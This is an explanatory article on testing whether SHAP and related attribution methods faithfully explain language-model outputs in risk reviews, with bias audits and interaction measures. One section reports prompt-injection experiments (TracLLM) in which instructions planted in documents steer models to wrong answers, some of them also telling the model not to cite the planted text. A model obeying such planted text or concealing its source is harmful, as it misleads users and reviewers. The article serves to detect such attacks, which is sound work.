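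The main weakness is that planted cues tend to be obvious. A method that finds an explicit instruction may still miss a slight bias that appears only when a certain name is combined with a career gap. The test also evaluates the method in general, so a good result doesn't guarantee that the chart for a particular applicant is right.

### Paraphrasing the input

In a paraphrase test, the analyst rewrites the prompt without changing its meaning, for example by replacing "a two-year career gap" with "two years out of work". The analyst checks that the score for the full prompt is about the same, then recomputes the attributions with the prompt divided into the same parts. The explanation passes if the attributions change no more than they do when the analyst recomputes them for the original prompt.

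An explanation can fail this test even if SHAP made no mistake. The assistant may respond differently to "career gap" and "out of work" when other parts of the prompt are missing, even if the full prompts get the same score. Either way, the chart describes one wording, and a reviewer shouldn't treat it as a description of how the assistant handles career gaps.

Passing a paraphrase test is only modest evidence that an explanation is faithful, because a method that always attributes the output entirely to the first sentence would pass every such test.

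### Recent tests on ratings and labels

Three studies from 2026 apply some of these tests to SHAP explanations of ratings or labels. None tests explanations of open-ended text.

In *From Scoring to Explanations* (2026), Bueno, Bühler and colleagues studied models that rate teachers' feedback from transcripts of primary-school maths lessons. Experts had rated 6,005 fifteen-minute segments from 1 to 7. They trained eight small language models on most of the segments, used SHAP to rank the sentences in the other 1,230, and deleted the top ten one at a time. They also had nine LLMs rate the same segments and list the ten sentences that mattered most, then deleted those. For six models, they repeated the test with random sentences of similar length.

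| Model | Who or what ranked the sentences | Fall in rating after ten ranked deletions | Fall after ten random deletions |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT large | SHAP | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| ALBERT base | SHAP | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| DeBERTa V3 large | SHAP | 0.05 | −0.06 |
| Qwen3 235B | The model itself | 0.39 | −0.04 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | The model itself | 0.17 | −0.08 |
| Mistral Small | The model itself | 0.03 | 0.02 |

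(The paper reports the average change per deletion, which the table multiplies by ten.)

SHAP clearly beat random deletion for BERT large, but ten deletions changed the rating by only a third of a point on a seven-point scale. An explanation can also be faithful to a model that has learned almost nothing about teaching. The small models gave nearly everyone a middling rating, and even the most accurate model, DeBERTa V3 large, had an average error of 0.96 points, the same as guessing the median every time.

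Bueno and colleagues conclude that SHAP is more faithful than the LLMs' own lists, but the evidence is weaker than this suggests. The largest fall in the rating came from deleting the sentences an LLM had listed for itself, although comparing falls across different models means little. On the small models, deleting SHAP's choices had more effect than deleting the LLMs', but SHAP had access to those models' responses and the LLMs didn't. The test also averages rises and falls, so a ranking that correctly found sentences pushing the rating in both directions could score close to zero.

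In SHAP's favour, deleting the sentence it ranked first for a small model often shifted an LLM's rating immediately, which suggests that the two kinds of model partly relied on the same text. Yet SHAP's top ten sentences and an LLM's top ten typically had only one or two in common, so a reviewer would get very different explanations from the two lists.

*Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition* (Sakib, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested paraphrases on three small film-review classifiers, BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT. Each word had a 20% chance of being replaced by a synonym from WordNet, a lexical database. On one set of 200 reviews, the paper's stability score for BERT fell from 0.110 to 0.095, a statistically significant drop (p = 0.021).

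The score measures how similar SHAP's values are for different reviews with the same label, such as two positive ones, before and after the synonym swaps. Two positive reviews may praise completely different things, so a score near 0.1 needn't indicate a problem. Because the score never compares a review with its own paraphrase, the explanation of every review could in principle change drastically while the average similarity between reviews stayed the same.

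Sakib and colleagues also report how much the models' confidence falls when the five words that SHAP ranked highest are masked. The figure is only 0.02 for BERT and 0.0025 for RoBERTa. They describe this measure in two incompatible ways, but if it is a fall in probability, the rankings barely passed a removal test. SHAP used just 100 model runs per review, which may have been too few.

El Kacemi and colleagues used LegalBERT, a small model trained on legal text, to predict the human-rights articles at issue in cases before the European Court of Human Rights. They trained two versions five times each, one normally and one with a penalty intended to weaken stereotypes, and explained 200 cases with Kernel SHAP.

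The penalty did not make the predictions fairer. The average gap between groups went from 0.149 to 0.156 for gender and from 0.119 to 0.117 for ethnicity, both within the normal variation between training runs. Sufficiency, measured by keeping the top 5% of tokens, got worse, going from 0.128 to 0.170 (lower is better). Comprehensiveness hardly changed. Pairing the words in the penalty at random had the same effect on sufficiency, so targeting stereotypes didn't cause the decline. The results support the researchers' conclusion that an auditor can't use changes in the explanations as a sign of changes in fairness.

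The sufficiency figures look doubtful as a measure of SHAP's faithfulness. For the normal model, keeping the top 1% of tokens gave 0.129 and keeping the top 10% gave 0.128, although ten times as many tokens should have brought the prediction much closer to the original. The sufficiency test is a more likely cause than Kernel SHAP's small number of samples. The test masks at least 90% of the document, and the researchers acknowledge that such inputs may make the model's probabilities unreliable. Kernel SHAP had only 128 samples for inputs of up to 512 tokens, far below the ten per part of the input that Randl and colleagues suggest, but a gradient-based method that doesn't sample coalitions gave almost equally flat figures, from 0.128 to 0.124.

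### Tests on generated text

Most faithfulness tests on generated text involve replies based on supplied documents. ContextCite (Cohen-Wang et al., 2024) is a common point of comparison. It fits a linear formula to the model's responses to shortened prompts. The formula gives most passages a weight of zero, and the remaining weights are the attributions. More recent methods include AttriBoT, which, as *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* explains, approximates leave-one-out effects by reusing stored computation, testing passages in groups and using smaller models in place of the large one.

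Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025) ran a large-scale planted-cue test in *TracLLM*. They inserted text at five places in documents averaging about 11,000 words, instructing the model, Llama 3.1 8B, to give a certain wrong answer. They then divided the documents into 100-word passages and used each method to identify the five passages most responsible for that answer. Precision is the share of the identified passages that contained the planted text.

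| Method | Precision | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model to cite its sources | 0.22 | 2 |
| Each passage alone | 0.94 | 4 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.17 | 192 |
| ContextCite (500 shortened prompts) | 0.72 | 411 |
| Shapley values, 5 random orders | 0.68 | 456 |
| Shapley values, 20 random orders | 0.95 | 1,876 |
| TracLLM | 0.94 | 404 |

The method in the second row gives the model one passage at a time and measures how likely the wrong answer becomes. Shapley values computed from 20 random orders of the passages scored 0.01 better but took over 400 times as long. With five orders, they scored 0.26 worse. On the experiment's other two document collections, the 20-order version scored 0.02 worse on one and the same on the other.

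Leave-one-out failed because the planted instruction appeared five times, so removing one copy left the others in place. A career gap mentioned in both the CV and the cover letter causes the same problem. Each copy also worked by itself, which made the test ideal for scoring passages alone. When Wang and colleagues planted two texts that worked only together, scoring passages alone found 14% of the planted text, while TracLLM found 95%. TracLLM narrows the search by scoring groups of passages, and it combines Shapley values with leave-one-out and scoring passages alone, which both need less computation. The paper doesn't list plain Shapley values in that comparison.

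Running both low-compute methods would cover many cases, since leave-one-out should detect texts that work only together. But both can miss a cause that is repeated and also depends on something else. Suppose a system prompt contains the same bad instruction twice, and the instruction takes effect only when the user asks about refunds. Neither copy has an effect alone, and removing one copy changes nothing, so both methods give each copy zero. The Shapley values are 1/6 for each copy and 2/3 for the user's question, so the Shapley calculation is worth the extra compute in a case like this.

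Asking the model for its sources did better with GPT-4o, which reached a precision of 0.74. But precision fell to 0.56 when the planted text also included an instruction not to cite it. A reviewer investigating a possible attack shouldn't rely on the model's own citations.

*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* compares ContextCite, AttriBoT, TracLLM and TokenShapley, which computes Shapley values for a nearest-neighbour stand-in. One test removes the top-ranked part of a news article and measures how far the log-probability of the summary falls. Another scores how well the attributions predict the relative effects of removing different parts, where 1 is perfect.

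| Method | Llama 3 8B: fall | Llama 3 8B: prediction | Qwen 3 32B: fall | Qwen 3 32B: prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 52.8 | 0.94 | 55.9 | 0.85 |
| AttriBoT | 52.5 | 0.85 | 64.0 | 0.84 |
| TracLLM | 42.8 | 0.82 | 49.1 | 0.71 |
| TokenShapley | 6.8 | 0.26 | 14.5 | 0.33 |

Removing TokenShapley's top choice caused a fall only 13% as large as removing AttriBoT's with Llama, and 23% as large with Qwen. This is stronger evidence against the stand-in than against Shapley values of the LLM itself, which the comparison doesn't include. The tests also favour the winners, AttriBoT and ContextCite. AttriBoT estimates the effect of removing one part, which the removal test measures, and ContextCite has the same kind of advantage on the prediction test as it had in the comparison by Xiao and colleagues.

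The same paper measures correct answers instead of log-probabilities in a test using multiple-choice cybersecurity questions, each with six supporting passages. With Qwen 3 32B, keeping only a method's top three passages preserved 78% to 100% of the accuracy gained from all six. Removing those three eliminated only 19% to 44% of the gain, because the other passages often contained the same information. TokenShapley did slightly better than ContextCite on both measures and about as well as AttriBoT, so its poor results on news summaries depended a good deal on the test.

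None of these removal tests can detect whether a model relies on a passage whose content it has already learned. Training the models on some of the passages considerably changed each method's rankings. *Cited but Unused* (2026) compares ways of telling whether an answer came from the supplied text or from the model's memory, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Leave-one-out and other passage-level methods scored 0.59 to 0.67. Comparing the model's probabilities for the disputed token with and without all the supplied text scored 0.79. For this question, a reviewer can skip passage-by-passage attributions and start with that comparison.

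### The minimum a reviewer should ask for

A reviewer should ask for results on the system under review, with the same output score, input parts and settings as the chart. Four tests are enough for a start:

1. **Removal and retention.** The analyst removes the top-ranked parts, then keeps only those, on at least 100 typical prompts. The report should give the results for random and leave-one-out rankings beside SHAP's, with intervals.
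2. **Realistic replacement.** The analyst repeats the removal test with natural substitutes for the important parts. If SHAP's advantage over a random ranking disappears, the chart mostly reflects reactions to missing text.
3. **Planted cues.** The analyst plants a cue that works alone, a repeated cue, and a pair that works only together, and adds an irrelevant sentence as a control. If the method finds a cue in 95 of 100 prompts, the margin of error is about four percentage points.
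4. **Paraphrase.** The analyst rewrites the case that the chart explains several times and reports the changes next to the variation between reruns.

If SHAP doesn't beat leave-one-out on the first three tests, the reviewer should ask for the leave-one-out effects instead, since they take less computation and are easier to interpret. If SHAP does no better than random, the reviewer should disregard the chart, even if it looks sensible.

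## What can be inferred from a correct attribution

A faithful SHAP chart can still lead a reviewer to the wrong conclusion. Suppose an analyst correctly computes Shapley values for two systems, using the probability of harmful text as the output score and a prompt with two parts, A and B. One system writes harmful text only when both parts are present, and the other does so when at least one is present.

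| Parts left in the prompt | Both needed | Either suffices |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| A | 0 | 0.9 |
| B | 0 | 0.9 |
| A and B | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Shapley value of A | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Shapley value of B | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Fall in score after removing A | 0.9 | 0 |

In the both-needed system, A adds nothing to an empty prompt and 0.9 to a prompt that already contains B. In the either-suffices system, A adds 0.9 to an empty prompt and nothing to a prompt that already contains B. The average is 0.45 in both systems, so their charts are identical. But if the company deletes A, the harm stops in the both-needed system and continues unchanged in the either-suffices system.

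Many other systems would produce the same chart. If the score is a probability, attributions of 0.45 to each of the two parts are compatible with anything from a fall of 1.0 to a rise of 0.1 in the score when the analyst removes A. Shapley's rule averages several changes, and with n parts the leave-one-out effect has a weight of only 1/n. An attribution alone therefore guarantees that removing the part would lower the score only if it exceeds (n − 1)/n, which is 0.5 for two parts, 0.67 for three and 0.9 for ten. In the recruitment example, the career gap's attribution of 0.333 is well below the threshold, even though removing the gap does lower the score.

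A part that never changes the score always gets an attribution of zero, so a non-zero attribution proves that the part changes the score in at least one coalition. The name's attribution of 0.133 therefore shows that the recruitment assistant doesn't ignore names, but not which other parts have to be present for the name to affect the score.

### A proof about guessing

Much of the theory on this problem concerns models with numerical inputs. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a general result about methods that are complete and linear. Completeness, also called efficiency, means that the attributions add up to the output minus the baseline. Linearity means that if the model adds up a separate function of each feature, a feature's attribution depends only on its own function. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients,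 which adds up the model's rates of change along a path from a baseline input to the actual one.

Bilodeau and colleagues treat reading an attribution as a statistical test. The user has two hypotheses about the model, for example that a small increase in a feature would raise the output or that it would lower it, and chooses between them using only the attributions. Specificity is the probability that the user keeps the first hypothesis when it is true. Sensitivity is the probability that the user rejects it when the alternative is true. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each, and always rejecting gives 0 and 1, so guessing always produces a sum of 1. The theorem states that no rule based on a complete and linear method can guarantee more:

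$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1$$

This holds if the range of possible models is rich enough, which it is for ordinary neural networks.

The proof constructs two models that have the same attribution but behave differently. Suppose a credit model uses only income, estimates a 30% risk of default for an applicant who earns £40,000, and averages 20% across the baseline applicants. SHAP therefore attributes 10 percentage points to income. The model's estimate for someone who earns £41,000 could be 31% or 29%. Adjusting the output at incomes far from £40,000 keeps the average at 20% in both versions, so the attribution stays the same. Bilodeau and colleagues can use this method to construct a model with any attribution and any behaviour near the applicant.

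A positive attribution doesn't show that increasing a feature would increase the output, and an attribution of zero doesn't show that the feature has no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues give the example of a 2021 study of cancer trials, which took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the study's measure of survival.

The theorem concerns the worst case. Specificity and sensitivity are the lowest values over all the models under consideration, so a method that misled users about only one model in a million would fail. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also looked at averages. For a family of very simple formulas with one input and one random coefficient, the sign of the attribution gave the wrong direction between 25% and 50% of the time.

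They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tabular and three image. For 20 examples from each dataset, they moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded the model's output. They then checked how well the attributions predicted whether increasing the feature raised the output and whether the output was unusually sensitive to it. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did well on the images.

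The results for tables are more convincing than those for images, where the researchers estimated SHAP values by blocking out groups of pixels but tested the effects of single pixels. Both tasks also suit gradients, which measure the effect of a small change, whereas SHAP compares the input with a whole population. Still, people do use SHAP for such tasks.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then querying the model directly. Suppose a user wants to know whether changing a feature by up to 5% can change the output by more than 1%, and knows that the output never changes faster than the input. Trying n random values in that range never causes a false alarm, and it detects a sensitive model with probability of at least

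$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2 \times 0.01}{0.05}\right)^n = 1 - 0.6^n$$

Five queries are enough for a 92% detection rate. The number needed rises exponentially with the number of features that can change together. For ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a detection rate of over 90% takes roughly 20,000 queries.

### How far the proof applies to text

The proof assumes continuous inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues say it would also work for discrete inputs with more than a few possible values, but a sentence that the analyst either keeps or deletes has only two. The credit example relied on changing the model's output at other incomes, and a sentence has no other values at which to do this. If the prompt has only one part, that part's attribution is the score with it minus the score without it, which is exactly the effect of removing it.

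The problem returns when two or more parts interact. Suppose a reviewer must decide from the chart alone whether removing A would end the harm. The both-needed and either-suffices systems have the same chart, so under any rule the reviewer answers "yes" with the same probability p for both. The reviewer is then right about the both-needed system with probability p and about the either-suffices system with probability 1 − p. Averaged over the two systems, the reviewer is right half the time, the same as with a coin toss.

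This is also a worst case, and nobody knows how often real prompts come close to it. But it is not unusual for a prompt to contain the same fact twice, or an instruction that takes effect only after a certain request.

Direct queries take much less work for text than for numerical features. The effect of removing part of the text is its leave-one-out effect. A reviewer who can specify a change doesn't need Shapley values to find its effect.

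### What an explanation adds to the prediction

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, ask whether an explanation tells someone anything about a model beyond what its prediction already does. They start with all the models the person considers possible and keep those that make the same prediction for the input. From this first set, they form a second by keeping only the models that would also receive the same explanation. The explanation is informative if the second set has a lower Rademacher complexity than the first. Rademacher complexity measures how well the best model in a set can fit random labels, so ruling out a few odd models isn't enough.

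Whether SHAP values are informative depends on how complex the model might be. A decision tree, for example, reaches its output through a series of yes-or-no questions. SHAP values are informative if the number of questions has a known limit, but not if it is unlimited. An applicant's SHAP values depend only on the tree's average output and on its outputs for inputs that share at least one exact value with the applicant, such as the same income to the penny. A tree of unlimited depth can therefore produce the same SHAP values and still give almost any outputs for a sample of other people.

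These results assume exact SHAP values, so a more accurate calculation wouldn't help. They cover tables of numbers. Günther and colleagues also prove that SHAP is informative when the output is constant within each cell of a known grid. Text parts come closer to this case, since three parts, each present or absent, form a grid of eight cells.

The setting isn't quite the same, because that version of SHAP averages over a population and doesn't delete anything. But we can count how much a chart reveals about a prompt. With three parts, the reader knows the full prompt's score, and the three attributions give three equations for the scores of the other seven coalitions, which leaves four scores free. With ten parts, there are ten equations for 1,023 unknown scores. The chart is informative, but the reader still knows very little about most coalitions.

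Günther and colleagues argue that the SHAP values for one rejection should place limits on the model's outputs for other inputs, because SHAP computes the values from those outputs. This is their answer to the objection that an explanation of one rejection need not reveal how the model treats anyone else. Their standard seems fair for a risk review, since the reviewer usually cares about the next applicant as well.

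### Features that guarantee a verdict

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, object to the way Shapley values rank features. They look for sets of features whose values guarantee the model's prediction whatever values the other features take. A set is minimal if dropping any feature would break the guarantee. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set, and irrelevant otherwise.

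One of their examples is a classifier with four yes-or-no features, which answers "yes" for six of the sixteen possible inputs. When the features are no, no, yes and yes, it answers "no". The first two values guarantee this answer, and so do the second and fourth. The Shapley values follow from the sixteen answers, with a negative value counting towards "no":

| Feature | Its value | Minimal sets that contain it | Shapley value |
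|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | {1, 2} | −0.125 |
| 2 | no | {1, 2} and {2, 4} | −0.333 |
| 3 | yes | none | +0.083 |
| 4 | yes | {2, 4} | 0 |

Feature 4 helps to guarantee the answer but gets zero, while the irrelevant feature 3 gets a non-zero value. Huang and Marques-Silva had demonstrated such cases in an earlier paper, *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), by searching through very small functions. They then proved that such cases exist for any number of features above two or three. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) makes the same argument with a small decision tree in which changing any one of three features flips the answer and the fourth feature is irrelevant.

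Huang and Marques-Silva seem to go too far in considering these results decisive against the use of Shapley values in explanations, because feature 3 does affect the classifier. If only feature 1 is "yes", switching feature 3 from "no" to "yes" changes the answer to "yes". Feature 3's Shapley value reflects effects like this one, which a search for guarantees leaves out.

Such effects can matter in a risk review. Suppose an assistant always writes harmful text when a particular retrieved document is in its prompt. The user's request would also produce harmful text by itself, but the company's safety instruction prevents this. When all three are present, the document alone guarantees the harm, and the request is irrelevant in Huang and Marques-Silva's sense. If harmful output scores 1 and other output scores 0, the Shapley values are 5/6 for the document, 1/3 for the request and −1/6 for the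 instruction. A reviewer should know about the request, because it would cause harm in a version of the system without the instruction. The existence proofs also don't establish how often misrankings occur in models trained on real data.

Minimal sets can reveal things that attributions can't. In the both-needed system, only A and B together guarantee the harm, whereas in the either-suffices system, either one alone does. With only a handful of parts, an analyst can choose a threshold for harm and read these sets from the table of coalition scores. For long prompts, proving a guarantee would take far too many runs.

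### Correlated features and retraining

A correct attribution describes one trained model, and retraining on the same data may produce a model with different attributions. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) study this problem in *The Attribution Impossibility* for features that carry much the same information. Their example is a credit model that uses income and the debt-to-income ratio. One training run may produce a model that relies mostly on income, while another may produce an equally good model that relies mostly on the ratio. SHAP can be correct about both models and still rank a different feature first in each.

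Caraker and colleagues conclude that a ranking of such features can't be faithful, stable and complete at the same time. Stable means that retraining doesn't change the ranking, and complete means that it orders every pair of features (a different meaning from Bilodeau and colleagues'). The core of the proof is that if two good models rank a pair of features in opposite orders, any single ranking of the pair must be wrong about one of the models. The researchers found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. They recommend averaging the attributions of at least 25 models and reporting a tie when the average doesn't separate two features.

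The short argument is sound, but the rest calls for more caution. The May 2026 preprint is by three independent researchers, and their evidence comes mainly from models of tabular data. They used proof-checking software to verify 305 theorems, which confirms that the theorems follow from the assumptions but not that the assumptions fit real models. They also wrongly say that Bilodeau and colleagues proved that completeness and linearity can't coexist. SHAP has both properties, and the theorem is about what users can infer from methods that have both.

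The recommendation to average over models is impractical for LLMs because it would require training 25 copies of a large model. Retraining doesn't affect a reviewer who is examining one fixed version, but it matters when the provider releases a new version, which may divide the credit among the inputs differently even if its answers are just as good. A large attribution to the career gap shows only that this assistant responds to career gaps, not that they predict poor work.

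### When the score is additive

The problem of the two identical charts disappears if the score is the sum of the parts' separate effects. Each part then adds the same amount to every coalition, so its Shapley value equals its leave-one-out effect. Similarly, if a model of numerical features adds up a separate function of each feature, SHAP gives exactly the difference between each feature's contribution and its average contribution.

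Günther and colleagues prove that for numerical features, SHAP is uninformative even in an additive model if the separate functions can be arbitrarily complicated. Someone who knows exactly what an income of £40,000 contributes may know nothing about what £41,000 contributes. Parts of a text don't have this problem because each part is either present or absent.

A quick way to check for additivity is to add up the leave-one-out effects, which should equal the full prompt's score minus the baseline. In the both-needed system, the sum is 1.8 instead of 0.9, and in the either-suffices system it is 0. A mismatch larger than the sampling error shows that some parts interact. A match suggests additivity but doesn't prove it, because positive and negative interactions can cancel. For ten parts, the check needs only 12 coalitions.

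Changing the scale can sometimes make a score additive. If one sentence triples the probability of harmful text whatever else is in the prompt, it always adds the same amount to the log-probability. No change of scale can make the score additive when an output requires both features A and B, or when either one is enough, because whether A changes the score at all depends on whether B is present.

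As another remedy, Günther and colleagues suggest that the developer could guarantee that explanations change only slowly within a certain distance of the input. They prove that such a guarantee makes gradient explanations informative for functions whose gradients have a known limit, but they don't prove this for SHAP. Distance is also hard to define for prompts, since changing one digit of a dose is a tiny edit with large consequences. A paraphrase test checks a few nearby prompts but can't guarantee anything about the others.

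### Measuring interactions

The most direct remedy is to report interactions alongside the attributions. For two parts, the interaction is the effect of both together minus their separate effects:

$$I(A,B) = v(AB) - v(A) - v(B) + v(\varnothing)$$

The interaction is 0.9 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +0.9 for the both-needed system and 0.9 − 0.9 − 0.9 + 0 = −0.9 for the either-suffices system. A positive interaction means that the parts have a larger effect together than the sum of their separate effects, and a negative one means that their effects overlap. The two systems' charts differ once they include this number.

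With three or more parts, the interaction between two of them can depend on the rest of the prompt. In the recruitment example, the interaction between name and gap is 0.20 without the job requirements and 0.30 with them. Researchers have proposed several ways to summarise such values, called interaction indices. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, list formulas for many of them, including these three:

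| Pair | Möbius coefficient | Shapley–Taylor index | Shapley interaction index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name and career gap | 0.20 | 0.233 | 0.25 |
| Name and job requirements | 0 | 0.033 | 0.05 |
| Career gap and job requirements | 0 | 0.033 | 0.05 |

The Möbius coefficient for a pair measures its interaction when no other part is present, and the 0.10 that requires all three parts together has its own coefficient. The Shapley–Taylor index, set here to stop at pairs, divides that 0.10 equally among the three pairs. The Shapley interaction index averages each pair's interaction with the third part absent and with it present. All three measures show the link between the name and the career gap, but their values differ, so an analyst who reports an interaction should name the index used.

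For a prompt with three parts, the analyst might as well print all eight coalition scores. A reader can use them to calculate any attribution or interaction and to look up the effect of a particular change.

### Finding interactions in long prompts

A report cannot list every interaction between tokens in a long prompt, because 200 tokens form 19,900 pairs and more than 1.3 million groups of three. Methods that calculate every interaction up to a certain size become impractical when the input has about 20 parts.

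*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) extended the search to about 1,000 parts by assuming that only a few interactions matter. Any table of coalition scores can be written as a sum with one term for each subset of parts. SPEX chooses coalitions using an error-correcting code, a scheme for recovering a message from a noisy signal. If most of the terms are close to zero, SPEX can identify the large ones from the pattern of scores.

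In an example from Kang and colleagues, a model rates the film review "Her acting never fails to impress." SHAP gives "never" and "fails" positive attributions, which looks odd because both words are negative. SPEX identifies an interaction between them. In tests on film reviews and two sets of questions about texts, SPEX predicted the models' scores for randomly shortened inputs up to 20% better than methods that score each part separately. For one question with 128 sentences of context, the strongest three-way interaction SPEX found consisted of exactly the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary for the answer.

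SPEX needs about 20,000 model runs for a prompt with 100 parts. ProxySPEX needs about a tenth as many for equally good predictions. It runs the model on random subsets of the parts, trains a set of small decision trees to predict the scores, and extracts the interactions from the trees. This works because when a group of parts interacts strongly, smaller groups within it usually do too. In 20 examples from each of two tasks, when a group was among the largest terms, over 80% of the groups formed by removing one part were too.

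Butler and colleagues tested ProxySPEX on film reviews, image captions and two question-answering tasks, using LLMs with 8 billion parameters for the questions. Its predictions were about 15% to 25% better than those of LASSO, a linear formula that gives most parts of the input a weight of zero. Butler and colleagues report that in the earlier tests of SPEX, SHAP did worse than predicting the average score every time. This is a good reason not to use Shapley values to make predictions about shortened prompts. It doesn't make the values wrong, because they divide up one score and aren't meant to predict others.

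ProxySPEX can miss an interaction if its parts have no average effect on their own. Suppose an assistant writes harmful text when exactly one of two instructions is present. Adding either instruction raises the score half the time and lowers it half the time, so a decision tree that chooses one split at a time finds no useful first split. Random coalitions also leave out about half the text, so the interactions may partly reflect how the model reacts to damaged prompts. Both teams acknowledge that lists of interactions are harder to read than ordinary attributions. In two of the tasks, ProxySPEX needed about 200 terms to keep its accuracy, far too many for a chart.

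A case study by Kang and colleagues shows why interactions are useful and why they need testing. They gave GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, an altered version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people. There is no reason to pull the lever, but the model got this wrong 92.1% of the time. SHAP attributed the error mainly to the two occurrences of "trolley". Using SPEX, they found that these two words acted together with "pulling" and "lever" to push the model towards the wrong answer. Kang and colleagues suggest that the model may have been responding to the famous version of the puzzle. This is plausible, and an analyst could test it by replacing the trolley with a runaway shopping cart and counting how often the model still gets the answer wrong.

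## Which risk questions attributions can help answer

An attribution explains a score the reviewer already has, but most of a risk review concerns replies nobody has seen yet. Attributions are therefore most useful early in an investigation, when the reviewer has a bad reply and needs to decide what to test.

| Review question | What an attribution contributes | What evidence settles it |
|---|---|---|
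| Which phrase led to this bad reply? | A shortlist of suspects | Reruns with the phrase replaced, in this prompt and others |
| Did a retrieved passage influence the reply? | A ranking of the passages | Reruns without the passage, or with one fact in it changed |
| Is the system biased against a group? | A reason to test a particular feature | Many applications, each run with names from different groups |
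| How often does it cause harm? | Nothing | The rate of harm in a random sample of realistic use |
| How severe is the harm? | Nothing | Expert assessment of the replies and their consequences |
| How will it respond to untried prompts? | Ideas for new test prompts | Varied test sets, deliberate attacks and monitoring in use |
| Could the model do something dangerous? | Almost nothing | Capability tests with the safeguards off |
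| What in its training caused this? | Nothing | Analysis of the training data, or retraining without the suspect data |
| Did it intend to mislead? | Which text changes how often it misleads | No single test, though experiments that vary incentives and oversight help |
| Is a chain of tool actions safe? | Clues about one step | Full runs in an isolated copy of the system, and a check of its permissions |

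*Shapley in Context* gives an example of the first use. Chen and Guo gave BART-large-MNLI, a small language model that sorts text into categories, a one-sentence description of a hedge fund that uses AI in its trading. The model assigned a 64% probability to the technology sector and only 14% to finance. The phrase "artificial intelligence and machine learning" had an attribution of +0.50 for technology and −0.20 for finance. "Quantitative investment management" and "trading strategies" had attributions of only +0.11 and +0.06 for finance.

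Chen and Guo conclude from one example sentence that the model is relatively insensitive to some financial terms and may need further training on financial text. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but in another of their examples, adding "lending" to a company's description raised the same model's probability for finance from 0.16 to 0.82, so it reacts strongly to some financial words. Before paying for more training, a company could run a few hundred descriptions of financial firms with and without the AI phrase and count the mistakes.

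Changing a fact in a retrieved passage is often a better test than deleting the passage. Suppose a bank's chatbot quotes a fee of £15, and an old price list gets the highest attribution. The reviewer can change the fee in the list to £25 and ask again. If the chatbot now quotes £25, it took the figure from the list. If it still quotes £15, it may have another source. A passage can also influence the reply without properly supporting it, because the chatbot could have misread the passage.

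Attributions don't show how often a situation arises. The name's value in the recruitment example would be 0.133 whether the company received one such application a year or a thousand a day. Whether attributions reflect the severity of harm depends on the score the analyst chose. If any harmful reply scores 1, an insult counts as much as instructions for making a nerve agent. A finer scale would help, but whoever rated the replies would be supplying the information about severity.

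Testing shortened versions of one prompt also provides little evidence about what other users will type. If a model refuses to explain how to make a toxin, SHAP may attribute the refusal to the system prompt. That is a good reason to try the request without the system prompt, but the attribution can't show whether the model knows how to make the toxin. Attributions can't establish intent either, because a model that misread a document and one that misrepresented it to reach a goal could have the same attributions.

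Chains of tool actions are even harder to assess. Suppose an agent, an LLM that uses tools to carry out a task, takes ten steps and each is safe 99% of the time. If the failures are independent, about 10% of runs contain an unsafe step. Steps that are harmless separately can also be harmful together. For example, an agent might read a confidential file and later post a summary online, and the attribution chart for each step could look normal.

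### Measuring bias by swapping names

The name's attribution of 0.133 shows that the recruitment assistant responded to one applicant's name. To find out whether it is biased against a group, the reviewer has to change the names on many applications and compare the verdicts:

1. Take a random sample of real applications, including people with and without career gaps.
2. Choose at least 20 names typical of each group, with a similar mix of ages and social backgrounds.
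3. Run each application twice, once with a random name from each group. Change any other text that reveals the original name, such as an email address.
4. Compare the rejection rates, with intervals, for all the applications and for important subgroups.

Before running the test, the reviewer should decide how large a difference would block approval. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* also used a paired audit to compare hiring models.

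Suppose the company tests 2,000 applications, 400 of them with a career gap. Group A contains names like the one in the original chart, and the assistant treats group B's names as though there were no name. The results, made up to match the earlier scores, might be:

| Applications | Rejected with group A names | Rejected with group B names | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a career gap (400) | 280 (70%) | 160 (40%) | 30 ± 7 |
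| Without a career gap (1,600) | 320 (20%) | 320 (20%) | 0 ± 3 |
| All (2,000) | 600 (30%) | 480 (24%) | 6 ± 3 |

With group A names, the assistant rejects 120 more of the 2,000 applications, and all 120 are from people with a career gap. The chart's 0.133 is not an estimate of either the 30-point difference for people with gaps or the 6-point difference overall.

The analyst might have missed the name's effect by charting a different rejection. The name has no effect unless the applicant has a career gap, so its attribution would have been exactly zero for the four in five applicants in this sample without one. A reviewer should therefore run the name-swapping test even if the first few charts look harmless.

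The intervals are reliable only if names within a group have similar effects. If three of the 20 names cause most of the difference, the intervals are too narrow, and the reviewer should also report the results for each name. The cause might then be something other than ethnicity or sex, such as a name shared with a notorious criminal.

A fair result for names would not prove that the assistant is unbiased. *Measuring Implicit Bias Using SHAP Feature Importance and Fuzzy Cognitive Maps* (2023) starts from the hypothesis that decisions can be biased against a protected group even when SHAP gives the protected feature, such as sex, a low value. For example, the assistant might ignore names but mark down people for other clues to their sex, such as having captained a women's football team. The reviewer can test such clues by swapping them in the same way.

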